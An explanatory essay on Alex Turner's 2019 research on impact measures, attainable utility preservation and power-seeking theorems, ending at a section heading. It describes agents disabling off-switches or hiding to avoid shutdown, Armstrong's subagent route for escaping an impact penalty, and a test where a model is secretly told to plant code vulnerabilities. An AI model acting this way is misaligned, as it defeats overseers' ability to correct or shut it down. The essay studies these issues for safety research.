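# Alex Turner's 2019 work on impact measures, attainable utility and power-seeking

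## Side effects, impact measures and Turner's definition of impact

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI agent's action changes things, so that a designer can penalize the agent for large changes. AI safety researchers proposed such measures to guard against a common mistake, in which a designer leaves something out of the agent's goal and the agent ruins it while pursuing that goal. In 2019 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argued that most earlier work was wrong to look for impact in the physical state of the world, and proposed comparing what an agent can achieve before and after an event. Turner had already used this idea in 2018 to build a method for limiting side effects, and in December 2019 added theorems about when agents do best by gaining power.

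### What the designer leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify wrecking something else. This kind of damage is called a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and the designers would not want.

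Correcting a reward function after the agent has acted may be too late. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat reward design as a game of several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, watch the agent optimise it, and then correct it. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place in the first round does little harm, but if it breaks expensive equipment, even a perfect reward function in the second round may not help, because the equipment needed for the task is gone.

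Stating this exactly takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the probability of each next state once the agent acts. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later reward: a reward of 1 counts in full on the first move, as $\gamma$ on the second, as $\gamma^2$ on the third. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most discounted reward possible, on average. The value of a state, $V^*_R(s)$, is that best total starting from $s$. The Q-value, $Q^*_R(s,a)$, is the total for an agent that takes action $a$ first, wise or not, and acts optimally from then on:

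$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the far side of the room and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The straight route takes two moves, the first of which breaks the vase, and the detour takes four. The Q-value is 0.9 for going straight and $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, for the detour. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase, for a gain of 0.17.

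### Two earlier measures

A natural remedy is to penalise the agent for changing the environment. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) divides the problem into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference from it, and a model that predicts what the agent's action will do. The crudest version uses the starting state as the default and penalises distance from it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such an agent would resist every change, including natural changes and those that people make. They also doubted that anyone could define distance neutrally, since a spinning fan is constant under one description and constantly changing under another.

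Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, took as their default the world in which nobody ever manages to switch the AI on. They gave the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is its task, $R$ here stands for the penalty, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. They put a ceiling on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no success at the task could pay for unlimited disruption. To compute $R$ they would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest gap, over all possible readings of these variables, between the probability of that reading if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off. Working with probabilities deals with chaos. An AI that makes breakfast for a capricious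 voter might swing a close election, but nobody could have predicted which way, so the breakfast adds little to the penalty.

The scheme doesn't require anyone to decide which variables matter, which is both its attraction and its weakness. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked. They hope that so many constraints would stop it before it gained that control.

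Their paper also contains a variant much closer to Turner's later idea. It takes a large set of utility functions, meant to include roughly everything humans care about, and checks whether learning that the AI is on would change the expected value of any of them. These expected values measure how well the world is likely to turn out according to each function, whereas Turner later measured how well an agent could do on each function if it tried.

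Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counted which states stay within reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\text{reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for distance. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the quantity is simply the best achievable probability of ever arriving. One could penalise an agent for making the default state hard to reach, but any irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty, and breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability averages over all states instead:

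$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\left(\text{reach}(s'_t;s) - \text{reach}(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the default state (the baseline), and $|S|$ is the number of states. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times the quantity above.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing from the start, that reason disappears. But a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt then has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the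 robot. Turner's answer was the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalised for a change only once.

If the vase in the robot's room can be whole or broken, and the robot can stand on the same squares in both cases, then breaking the vase makes half of all states permanently unreachable. With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability gives this a score of 1/2. With a stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty of $\beta/2$ once, when it breaks the vase, so the detour is the better route for any $\beta$ above about 0.34. If the task were to make an omelette, every way of completing it would break eggs, and a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

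### Impact as a change in what an agent can achieve

Turner's illustrated series of posts, *Reframing Impact*, begins with the more basic question of why some things seem like big deals to people at all. He answered it in the post *Attainable Utility Theory*, on 27 September 2019. Turner holds that when people judge whether an event matters to them, they ask: "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" He defines impact as that change and calls the ability itself attainable utility. In the formal work, attainable utility is the optimal value function of some reward function. For example, a second goal for the robot's room could give a reward of 1 for placing the vase on a shelf three moves away. The attainable utility for that goal is 0.81 at the start and zero once the vase is broken.

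Impact defined this way depends on the person and their situation. Turner (2019) observed in *Deducing Impact* that a traffic jam is a big deal to a late commuter and to hardly anyone else. Impact also depends on what the person expected. People who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would feel no further impact from that prospect, but news that the sun would last would have an enormous impact on them.

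Turner then divides impact into two kinds. Value impact matters to agents with particular goals. His example is the Pebblehoarders, imaginary robots that value only collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, it would be a catastrophe for them but would hardly matter to a human. Objective impact matters to agents in general. A meteor striking the planet an agent is on has objective impact, because even a Pebblehoarder can't collect pebbles if it is destroyed. Many events have both kinds of impact. Someone who wins a promotion may value the post itself, which is value impact, while the extra money is useful for almost any goal. Objective impact still depends on an agent's situation, so a Pebblehoarder on its home planet loses nothing when a meteor hits Earth. It also doesn't apply to agents that rate all outcomes as equally good, which Turner sets aside as contrived.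 The later work builds on objective impact, because a change in an agent's ability to achieve nearly any goal is close to what people ordinarily call a change in its power.

If this is right, then particles, objects and lists of variables are the wrong things to measure. Jumbling stars that nobody will ever reach would be a vast physical change but would matter to no one. Losing one's keys or being stuck in a locked room can matter a great deal, even though it barely changes the physical world. Turner also argues that the feeling of impact cannot depend on a detailed description of the world, because a person with no idea what matter consists of would feel a $20,000 bonus just as keenly as a physicist would. He grants that something physical must differ for an event to matter, and that an agent's picture of the world must be detailed enough to represent what the agent cares about.

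The argument is a strong objection to Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, but a much weaker one to relative reachability, which already measures the agent's ability to reach states. Krakovna and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, attainable utility reduces to reachability if the agent is given, for each state, a reward function that gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Turner's approach also allows goals other than reaching a particular state.

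### Hard cases

Readers proposed counterexamples to the definition in the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*. One imagined a distant planet of aliens whose joys and sufferings cancel out exactly by the reader's own moral standards, and which nobody could ever have affected. Somebody then vaporises it. This does not change the reader's prospects, but the commenter insisted that it still feels like a big deal. Turner did not share that feeling, and replied that learning a fact is a different experience from suffering an impact. Another commenter, Slider, described a taxi driver who is indifferent between destinations. The passenger's address changes everything the driver does next but leaves the driver no better or worse off. Turner again saw information without impact, while Slider thought "impact" meant exactly this kind of change of plans.

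These exchanges end without agreement because the claim can be read as either a definition or a description of what people feel. When a reader worried that it was a tautology, Turner agreed that it was. The alien planet does not refute the definition, since a definition cannot be false. The description could well be false, and Turner's evidence for it was introspection and the reactions of about twenty people who had seen the first part of the series. That is weak evidence for a theory of human psychology, but a designer of impact measures can use the definition without knowing whether the theory is true.

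False beliefs cause more trouble. If a thief empties someone's savings account, the owner can immediately achieve much less but feels no impact until they find out. In his replies, Turner says that people feel impacted when they change their minds about how well they can get what they want. That seems right as a description, but it would be dangerous as an objective, because an AI told to keep people's *believed* prospects high could do so by deceiving them. It might distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff, because noticing would lower the driver's estimate. Preserving people's *actual* prospects avoids this problem but raises another. One reader pointed out that some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and nobody can say which actions preserve the attainable happiness of something that does not exist. Turner accepted that the formal definitions were not good enough to serve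 as an AI's explicit objective. The practical method, attainable utility preservation, avoids the question by penalising changes in the agent's own ability to achieve a set of goals, with no model of what any human believes or wants.

### The order of the works

Turner published the method before the explanation. His index of posts on impact regularization dates "Towards a New Impact Measure", which introduced attainable utility preservation, to 18 September 2018. The first version of "Conservative Agency" followed on 26 February 2019, and Turner and colleagues presented the paper at an AI safety workshop in Macao that August. By the time Turner discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021), its title was "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation".

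The first part of *Reframing Impact*, on what impact is, ran from 20 September to 7 October 2019. The second part, on how agents affect one another, continued in February 2020 with posts on the "attainable utility landscape" (10 February) and the catastrophic convergence conjecture (14 February). The third part, on penalising impact, ran from 22 February to 28 February, when the series ended.

Turner released his paper on power, "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power", as sole author on 3 December 2019, between the first part and the February posts. Later versions replaced it under the same entry, so readers now find it as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). The version that appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), has four additional authors and different theorems.

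## Attainable utility preservation, its tests and its critics

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) turns Turner's definition of impact into a number that a designer can subtract from an agent's reward. The designer supplies the task reward $R$ and a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, goals that serve only to compute the penalty. Turner and colleagues define

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

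where $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Each term compares how well the agent could do on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now with how well it could do if it waited a step. In both cases the Q-value assumes that the agent pursues goal $i$ from then on.

The raw size of these numbers means little, because multiplying a reward function by ten makes its Q-values ten times as large and leaves the best policy unchanged. The method therefore divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it waits:

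$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

The agent then maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$ instead of $R$. The weight $\lambda$ loosely expresses how far the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

If the only auxiliary function in the room with the vase is the goal of putting the vase on the shelf, waiting a step leaves a Q-value of $0.9 \times 0.81$, or about 0.73, and breaking the vase leaves zero. For breaking the vase, the penalty before scaling equals the scale, so the robot receives the full penalty of $\lambda$ for a shortcut worth 0.17. A step that brings the robot one move nearer the shelf is also penalized, by about $0.11\lambda$, because it raises the Q-value to 0.81.

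The correct reward function need not be among the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues assume that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor makes it harder to achieve every goal that requires a clean floor, and the goal the designers should have specified may well be one of them.

### Waiting, and being switched off

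The stepwise inaction baseline keeps the agent from undoing its own successes. But it restarts the comparison with doing nothing after every action, and Krakovna has described a case where this does harm. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Closing it would change what happens relative to doing nothing, so the agent is penalized for it. Turner had no clean way to keep the baseline's benefits without this fault when the interviewer on AXRP raised the case in 2021.

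Driving raises a similar problem. If the agent does nothing at the wheel, the car crashes, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step for avoiding a crash. In the post *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner replied that such cases need a better definition of inaction. That seems right, but the designer must then find a safe default for each environment, and some environments may not have one.

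The absolute value in the formula means that AUP penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals as well as losses. Its purpose is to make the agent accept shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and the agent could hide in the factory. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. If it hides, it keeps its abilities, which counts as a large gain relative to doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but AUP penalises the gain. AUP also penalises an agent that shuts itself down unprompted, because that is a large loss.

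This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose a single auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. With $\gamma = 0.996$, staying on forever has a value of $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. Turner and colleagues assign a Q-value of 250 to disabling the switch immediately and $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$ to waiting one step, so the penalty for disabling is only 1. (Strictly, the gap should be zero, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off.) Comparing disabling with actual shutdown, which has a value of 0, would give a penalty of 250. After scaling, and with $\lambda = 0.67$, the one-step penalty is less than 0.003, too small to deter the agent when the task reward is 1.

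An agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would disable the switch on its second step, so "waiting" never leads to shutdown in the calculation. Giving the agent a model of its environment fixes this. The agent imagines disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. Doing nothing throughout ends with the agent switched off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

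### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, where the agent has at most 20 steps and can move one square or stay put at each step. In *Options*, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner. In *Damage*, a person paces across the route. In *Correction*, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished. In *Offset*, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should then leave the vase alone. In *Interference*, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

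Each trial used 30 auxiliary functions drawn at random, each of which gave every state a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and $\lambda$ was 0.67. An agent scored 1 for finishing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it never observed that deduction. "Model-free AUP", the version without lookahead, learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. Its learning curves are averages over 50 trials. The other AUP agents used the Q-values it had learned and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability, an ordinary learner with no penalty, and versions of AUP with one design choice changed.

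| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with lookahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction-from-the-start baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
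| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures follow from the design choices. The losses-only agent disables the off-switch because it incurs no penalty for staying on. The agent whose baseline is the starting state stops the pallet, and the agent whose baseline is never having acted puts the vase back on the belt.

Relative reachability fails *Correction* and *Offset* for the same reasons, since it ran with a losses-only penalty and the inaction-from-the-start baseline. The table therefore compares design choices, and gives little evidence about whether measuring attainable utility is better than measuring reachability. Turner and colleagues themselves expect that relative reachability would also pass all five levels with a stepwise baseline and an absolute-value penalty, and they note that Krakovna and colleagues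 got it to pass *Offset* by leaving reachability undiscounted. They claim that AUP scales better because it needs one Q-function for each auxiliary goal, whereas relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, which soon becomes impossible.

The number of auxiliary goals the method needs is therefore important. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random functions before one resembled "don't wedge the crate in the corner". In the test that varied the number, five were enough. This supports the hypothesis that the values of different goals rise and fall together, though only on very small boards (*Correction* has about 19 states). Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for the result, and that he wrote the paper on power partly to find one.

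$\lambda$ did not need to be set very precisely. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the agent incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$ for finishing. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal. A designer can therefore start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low and seeing what damage the agent does.

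A year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, with billions of states. They used a single auxiliary function that a neural network had derived from random exploration. On the hardest of four tasks, AUP had 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On another task it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and on a third it earned less reward. Adding auxiliary functions did not help. With eight, the agent's reward on one task fell from 30.9 to 0.2, which surprised the researchers and fits poorly with the gridworld results.

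### Whether low impact is worth having

Some researchers doubted that even a perfect impact measure would help much. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote about a $30,000 grant to Turner. Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics in public, sought criticism early and produced new ideas quickly. But he thought work on impact measures "very unlikely" to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and said other researchers agreed. He recommended the grant because people whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work, and asked readers not to take it as an endorsement of the research direction.

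Turner responded that April by publicly asking for the best reasons for pessimism and offering several of his own. A working impact measure might do nothing to teach an AI what people value. Penalties also slow systems down, so competitors would be tempted to weaken the penalties, and the first to set one too low could cause the disaster that everyone else had avoided. He also quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who asked what "low impact" could mean for an AI whose job is to help people through a fast-changing world. Christiano expected things to go wrong more through people gradually losing control of events than through one huge accident.

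Turner argued for AUP in early 2020. If catastrophes come from agents gaining power, as he conjectured, then an agent penalized for gaining power has little reason to cause one. He was even more confident about AI less capable than humans, where he expected AUP to more or less solve the problem of side effects. In June 2021 he qualified this, saying that a robot's Q-values will reflect the damage when it breaks a nearby object, but an agent's Q-values may not reflect effects its actions have on the other side of the world.

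The qualification concerns a basic feature of AUP, since the futures it protects are the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. On AXRP, Turner defended this by arguing that nobody knows how to specify a human's possible actions, and that there is a limit to how badly things can go for people if they can still correct the agent and it can still do the right thing. This defence holds only to the extent that the agent's abilities correspond to what people need.

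By the time of that interview, Turner had moved much closer to the pessimists' view. He still thought AUP could be useful for stopping robots from breaking things, but he was less excited about it as a way to make very advanced AI safe. He thought that firms would keep raising the impact they permitted, and that the method did nothing about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. Habryka's doubt has held up well, at least about the ambitious version of the project.

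### The agent that builds another agent

Stuart Armstrong's objection was more technical, and it would apply even if everyone agreed to use AUP. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (February 2020), he pointed out that the penalty depends on what the agent *could* do if it switched to an auxiliary goal. A capable agent might keep its attainable utility for that goal constant, while changing a great deal else, by building a second agent. The second agent would be instructed to help or hinder the first just enough to keep that utility unchanged, for as long as the first pursues the auxiliary goal. The first agent never actually pursues that goal, and once the second can tell that it isn't doing so, the second can act without restriction.

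With the stepwise baseline, the penalty does not restrict the second agent at all, because the first agent does nothing from then on and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. A baseline in which the first agent had never acted would place some restrictions on the second agent, but the second agent could still gain power that the penalty should have prevented. Armstrong thought this hurt AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is supposed to stop an agent from becoming too strong, and building a second agent defeats that purpose. Relative reachability aims to keep the agent able to reach many states, which building a second agent does not undermine.

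The second agent is the clearest example of a wider problem. Any agent that can restrict its own future actions can lower its measured abilities without giving up what it wants. In the comments, one reader concluded that a robust measure would need particular facts about its environment, for instance to tell humans from subagents. Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. His reply does not address Armstrong's point, since the agents in SafeLife could not construct and program another agent.

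A few days after Armstrong's post, Turner proposed a variant of AUP for very capable agents that closes some related loopholes. He had considered using survival as the single auxiliary goal, since staying on is useful for almost anything. But a sufficiently clever agent could build a machine that limits its survival whenever it tries to maximise survival, and then gather power for its real task without any change in the measured quantity. Turner's fix was to drop the separate auxiliary goal and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve *its own* goal:

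$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after waiting. The numerator counts only gains and leaves out the reward earned on the current step, so the agent may collect reward now but is penalized for putting itself in a better position to collect it later. The denominator is the value the agent loses by waiting a step, and it keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent grows more powerful and each further gain becomes small. If waiting loses nothing, the agent just waits. Turner reasoned that an agent can't secretly improve at $R$ while appearing not to, because the penalty is now based on $R$ itself. In *Correction*, the agent left the off-switch alone under the new version at any $\lambda$ above 0.125, whereas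 under the simple version it disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ exceeded 1.

It did not solve the problem of the second agent. Armstrong showed that the builder could program the second agent to waste a turn if finished on time and to start at once if finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing then offer the same prospects at each point, so the penalty for building disappears. Turner basically agreed that the problem was real, but replied that people had often declared AUP doomed over what turned out to be a fixable design choice, and that this would probably prove to be another. He conceded that the problem had survived all his other fixes, and that this was some evidence that it was harder. I would put more weight on that evidence than he did, because the earlier faults came from particular baselines and scaling terms, while this one comes from AUP's central idea, which is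 to define impact by what an agent could do.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on AUP, mostly in altered form. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the task last. The fourth is a version of AUP for agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world and must rely on their beliefs about it. Nayebi proves that, under stated assumptions, an agent with these priorities waits for human approval and leaves its off-switch working. AUP is no longer the main safeguard in this design, because separate objectives protect the switch.

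In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three weaknesses of the original method: it needs optimal Q-functions for the auxiliary goals, it has no principled way of choosing $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any evaluator, and they raise $\lambda$ after a harmful action and lower it after safe ones. In one experiment, small language models reviewed code from a stronger model secretly instructed to plant vulnerabilities in some patches. The method held vulnerable patches to its 5% target, compared with 55% without oversight, but the share of issues solved fell from 29% to 14%.

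Overman and Bayati also tested AUP with a fixed $\lambda$, in a gridworld where the danger of harming wildlife changes with the seasons. AUP caused harm about as often as their own method but earned less reward, and in winter, when there was little to harm, it sometimes stood still for long stretches. They designed this world to expose the weakness of a fixed $\lambda$, so the result is unsurprising, but the weakness is real for any agent in changing conditions.

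Side effects remain common in current systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models took some unauthorised action in 15.2% of runs, such as forwarding one of two identically titled emails without asking which the user meant. To detect such actions, the authors specified which changes the user had authorised in each task. Turner had hoped to spare designers this kind of enumeration.

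## Power as average optimal value and the theorems of December 2019

Turner's paper on power builds on an older claim about AI called instrumental convergence, the idea that the same actions serve a wide range of goals. For example, someone who must get to a random point on Earth as fast as possible will probably start by driving to the nearest airport. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources, tendencies he called "basic AI drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares found such arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built a small mathematical model. They assumed that the agent's goals depend on resources. Turner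 wanted to drop that assumption and derive the tendency from the structure of the environment alone.

### The debate of September 2019

While Turner was still looking for the right definitions, several prominent AI researchers publicly debated instrumental convergence. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in a *Scientific American* opinion piece that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed.

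Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a toy MDP in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off on the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy presses the button however small the chance of interference, even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct.

LeCun accepted the logic but thought it irrelevant. He said the robot has no further reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. He also argued that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective. They could correct the objective when problems appeared, he said, and build specialised machines to stop others that went wrong. Russell answered that companies already choose bad objectives for powerful systems. He cited LeCun's own example of Facebook, which had once maximised clicks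 and then had to stop.

Zador granted that killing humans might solve the coffee problem, but thought that the scenarios in which it was the *best* solution were "probably close to a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share of the total. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can handle misaligned objectives, and that LeCun and Zador might accept 99.9% confidence where Russell would not.

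Russell's example is correct, but it is a single environment built to make the point, so it cannot show how common such behaviour would be. Zador's argument did at least address how common it would be. Turner later complained that nobody in the debate had stated the question they should have been discussing, which was how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's goal. To answer it, he needed a definition of power and a way of counting goals.

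### A formula for power

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and makes this exact by averaging attainable utility over many goals. Take a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over numbers between 0 and 1, such as the uniform distribution, and give each state an independent draw from it as its reward. A full set of draws is one reward function, with its own optimal value at a state $s$. The average of these optimal values over all reward functions is $V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma)$, and

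$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}]\right)$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, because $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Without this fraction, the values would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

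In Turner's favourite example, the agent can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and its choice is permanent. If each option's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. With three options, the agent can therefore expect $3/4$ per step, and its POWER is $3/4$. If candy were the only option, POWER would be $1/2$, the lowest value it can take. As the number of options grows, POWER approaches 1.

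Delay reduces POWER. Suppose one state offers two lasting options immediately, while another offers three after one step in a corridor. The first state has a POWER of $2/3$. The second has a POWER of $(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\frac{3}{4}$, which is larger only if the agent is patient enough that $\gamma$ exceeds $2/3$.

A simpler measure, the number of reachable states, ignores how long the agent can stay in them. An agent that can visit a good state for only one step reaches as many states as an agent that can remain there, but it has less control over its future and lower POWER. Turner made a similar criticism of empowerment, a measure from information theory developed by Christoph Salge and colleagues. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state $n$ steps later. When actions have deterministic results, this is the logarithm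 of the number of states the agent could be in by then, so it also ignores how long the agent can stay in them. Its value depends on an arbitrary choice of $n$ as well, and Turner drew a small environment in which it jumps up and down as $n$ alternates between even and odd.

### What most goals favour

POWER measures how well an agent can do on average, but not what the agent will do. Turner measured how likely a course of action is by the share of reward functions, under the chosen distribution, for which it is optimal. Version 1 of the paper calls this share the optimality measure, written $\mu$, and later versions call it optimality probability. In Turner's terms, instrumental convergence exists when optimal agents are more likely to take one action than another.

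Suppose the agent can reach candy immediately but must wait a step to reach the chocolate or the hug. The waiting state also has a random reward. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next state matters, and candy and waiting are equally likely to have the higher reward, so each is optimal for half of all goals. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, only the three lasting options matter. Each is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of goals.

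The cases in between follow from a short calculation. Waiting is optimal when the candy's reward is below $(1-\gamma)w + \gamma m$, where $w$ is the reward for waiting and $m$ the better of the other two. The chance that a uniform draw falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the share of goals that favour waiting is its average:

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

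Turner proved that instrumental convergence exists somewhere ahead of a state if and only if the optimality measure of some path from that state changes with $\gamma$. An environment where $\gamma$ never affects which choice is best therefore has no instrumental convergence.

The theorems of version 1 rest on strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, each action in a given state has only one possible result, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent also acts optimally, which trained systems may not do. Turner defended using the same distribution for every state by arguing that a tailored one could make any part of the environment look convergent. For example, if only candy ever gave a reward, every goal would favour candy.

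### Counting places to end up

The most solid results in version 1 apply to environments where every path worth taking ends in a state that the agent then never leaves. Let $C$ be the set of these end states that the agent can reach, and $C_1$ some part of it. Theorem 46 gives the share of goals for which a fully farsighted agent ends up in $C_1$:

$$\mu(F_{C_1}, 1) = \frac{|C_1|}{|C|}$$

Here $F_{C_1}$ stands for the paths that end in $C_1$, and the 1 stands for the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof is that, in this limit, rewards along the way don't affect the average, so the agent heads for the end state with the highest reward, and each end state is equally likely to have it. It follows that if one set of end states is more than $K$ times as large as another, more than $K$ times as many goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller one (Corollary 47).

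Turner applied the corollary to Tic-Tac-Toe, assuming that the opponent's replies are fixed and that the final board repeats forever. If five of the agent's moves end the game immediately and a sixth leaves five other endings within reach, the sixth is optimal for half of all goals and each of the others for a tenth. Most of these goals have nothing to do with winning, since they assign random numbers to boards. The tendency to prolong the game comes entirely from its rules. For the same reason, most farsighted agents stay alive in Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and survival keeps many others available.

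The Pac-Man argument extends easily to shutdown. A later revision by Turner, Smith and colleagues uses an 11-state gridworld from Russell's textbook, where the agent can stay in any state. If one dead-end square represents shutdown, avoiding it is optimal for 10/11 of goals. The figure depends on representing shutdown as a single state, but the reasoning is sound for any environment where that representation is fair.

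### Theorem 48 and its reading

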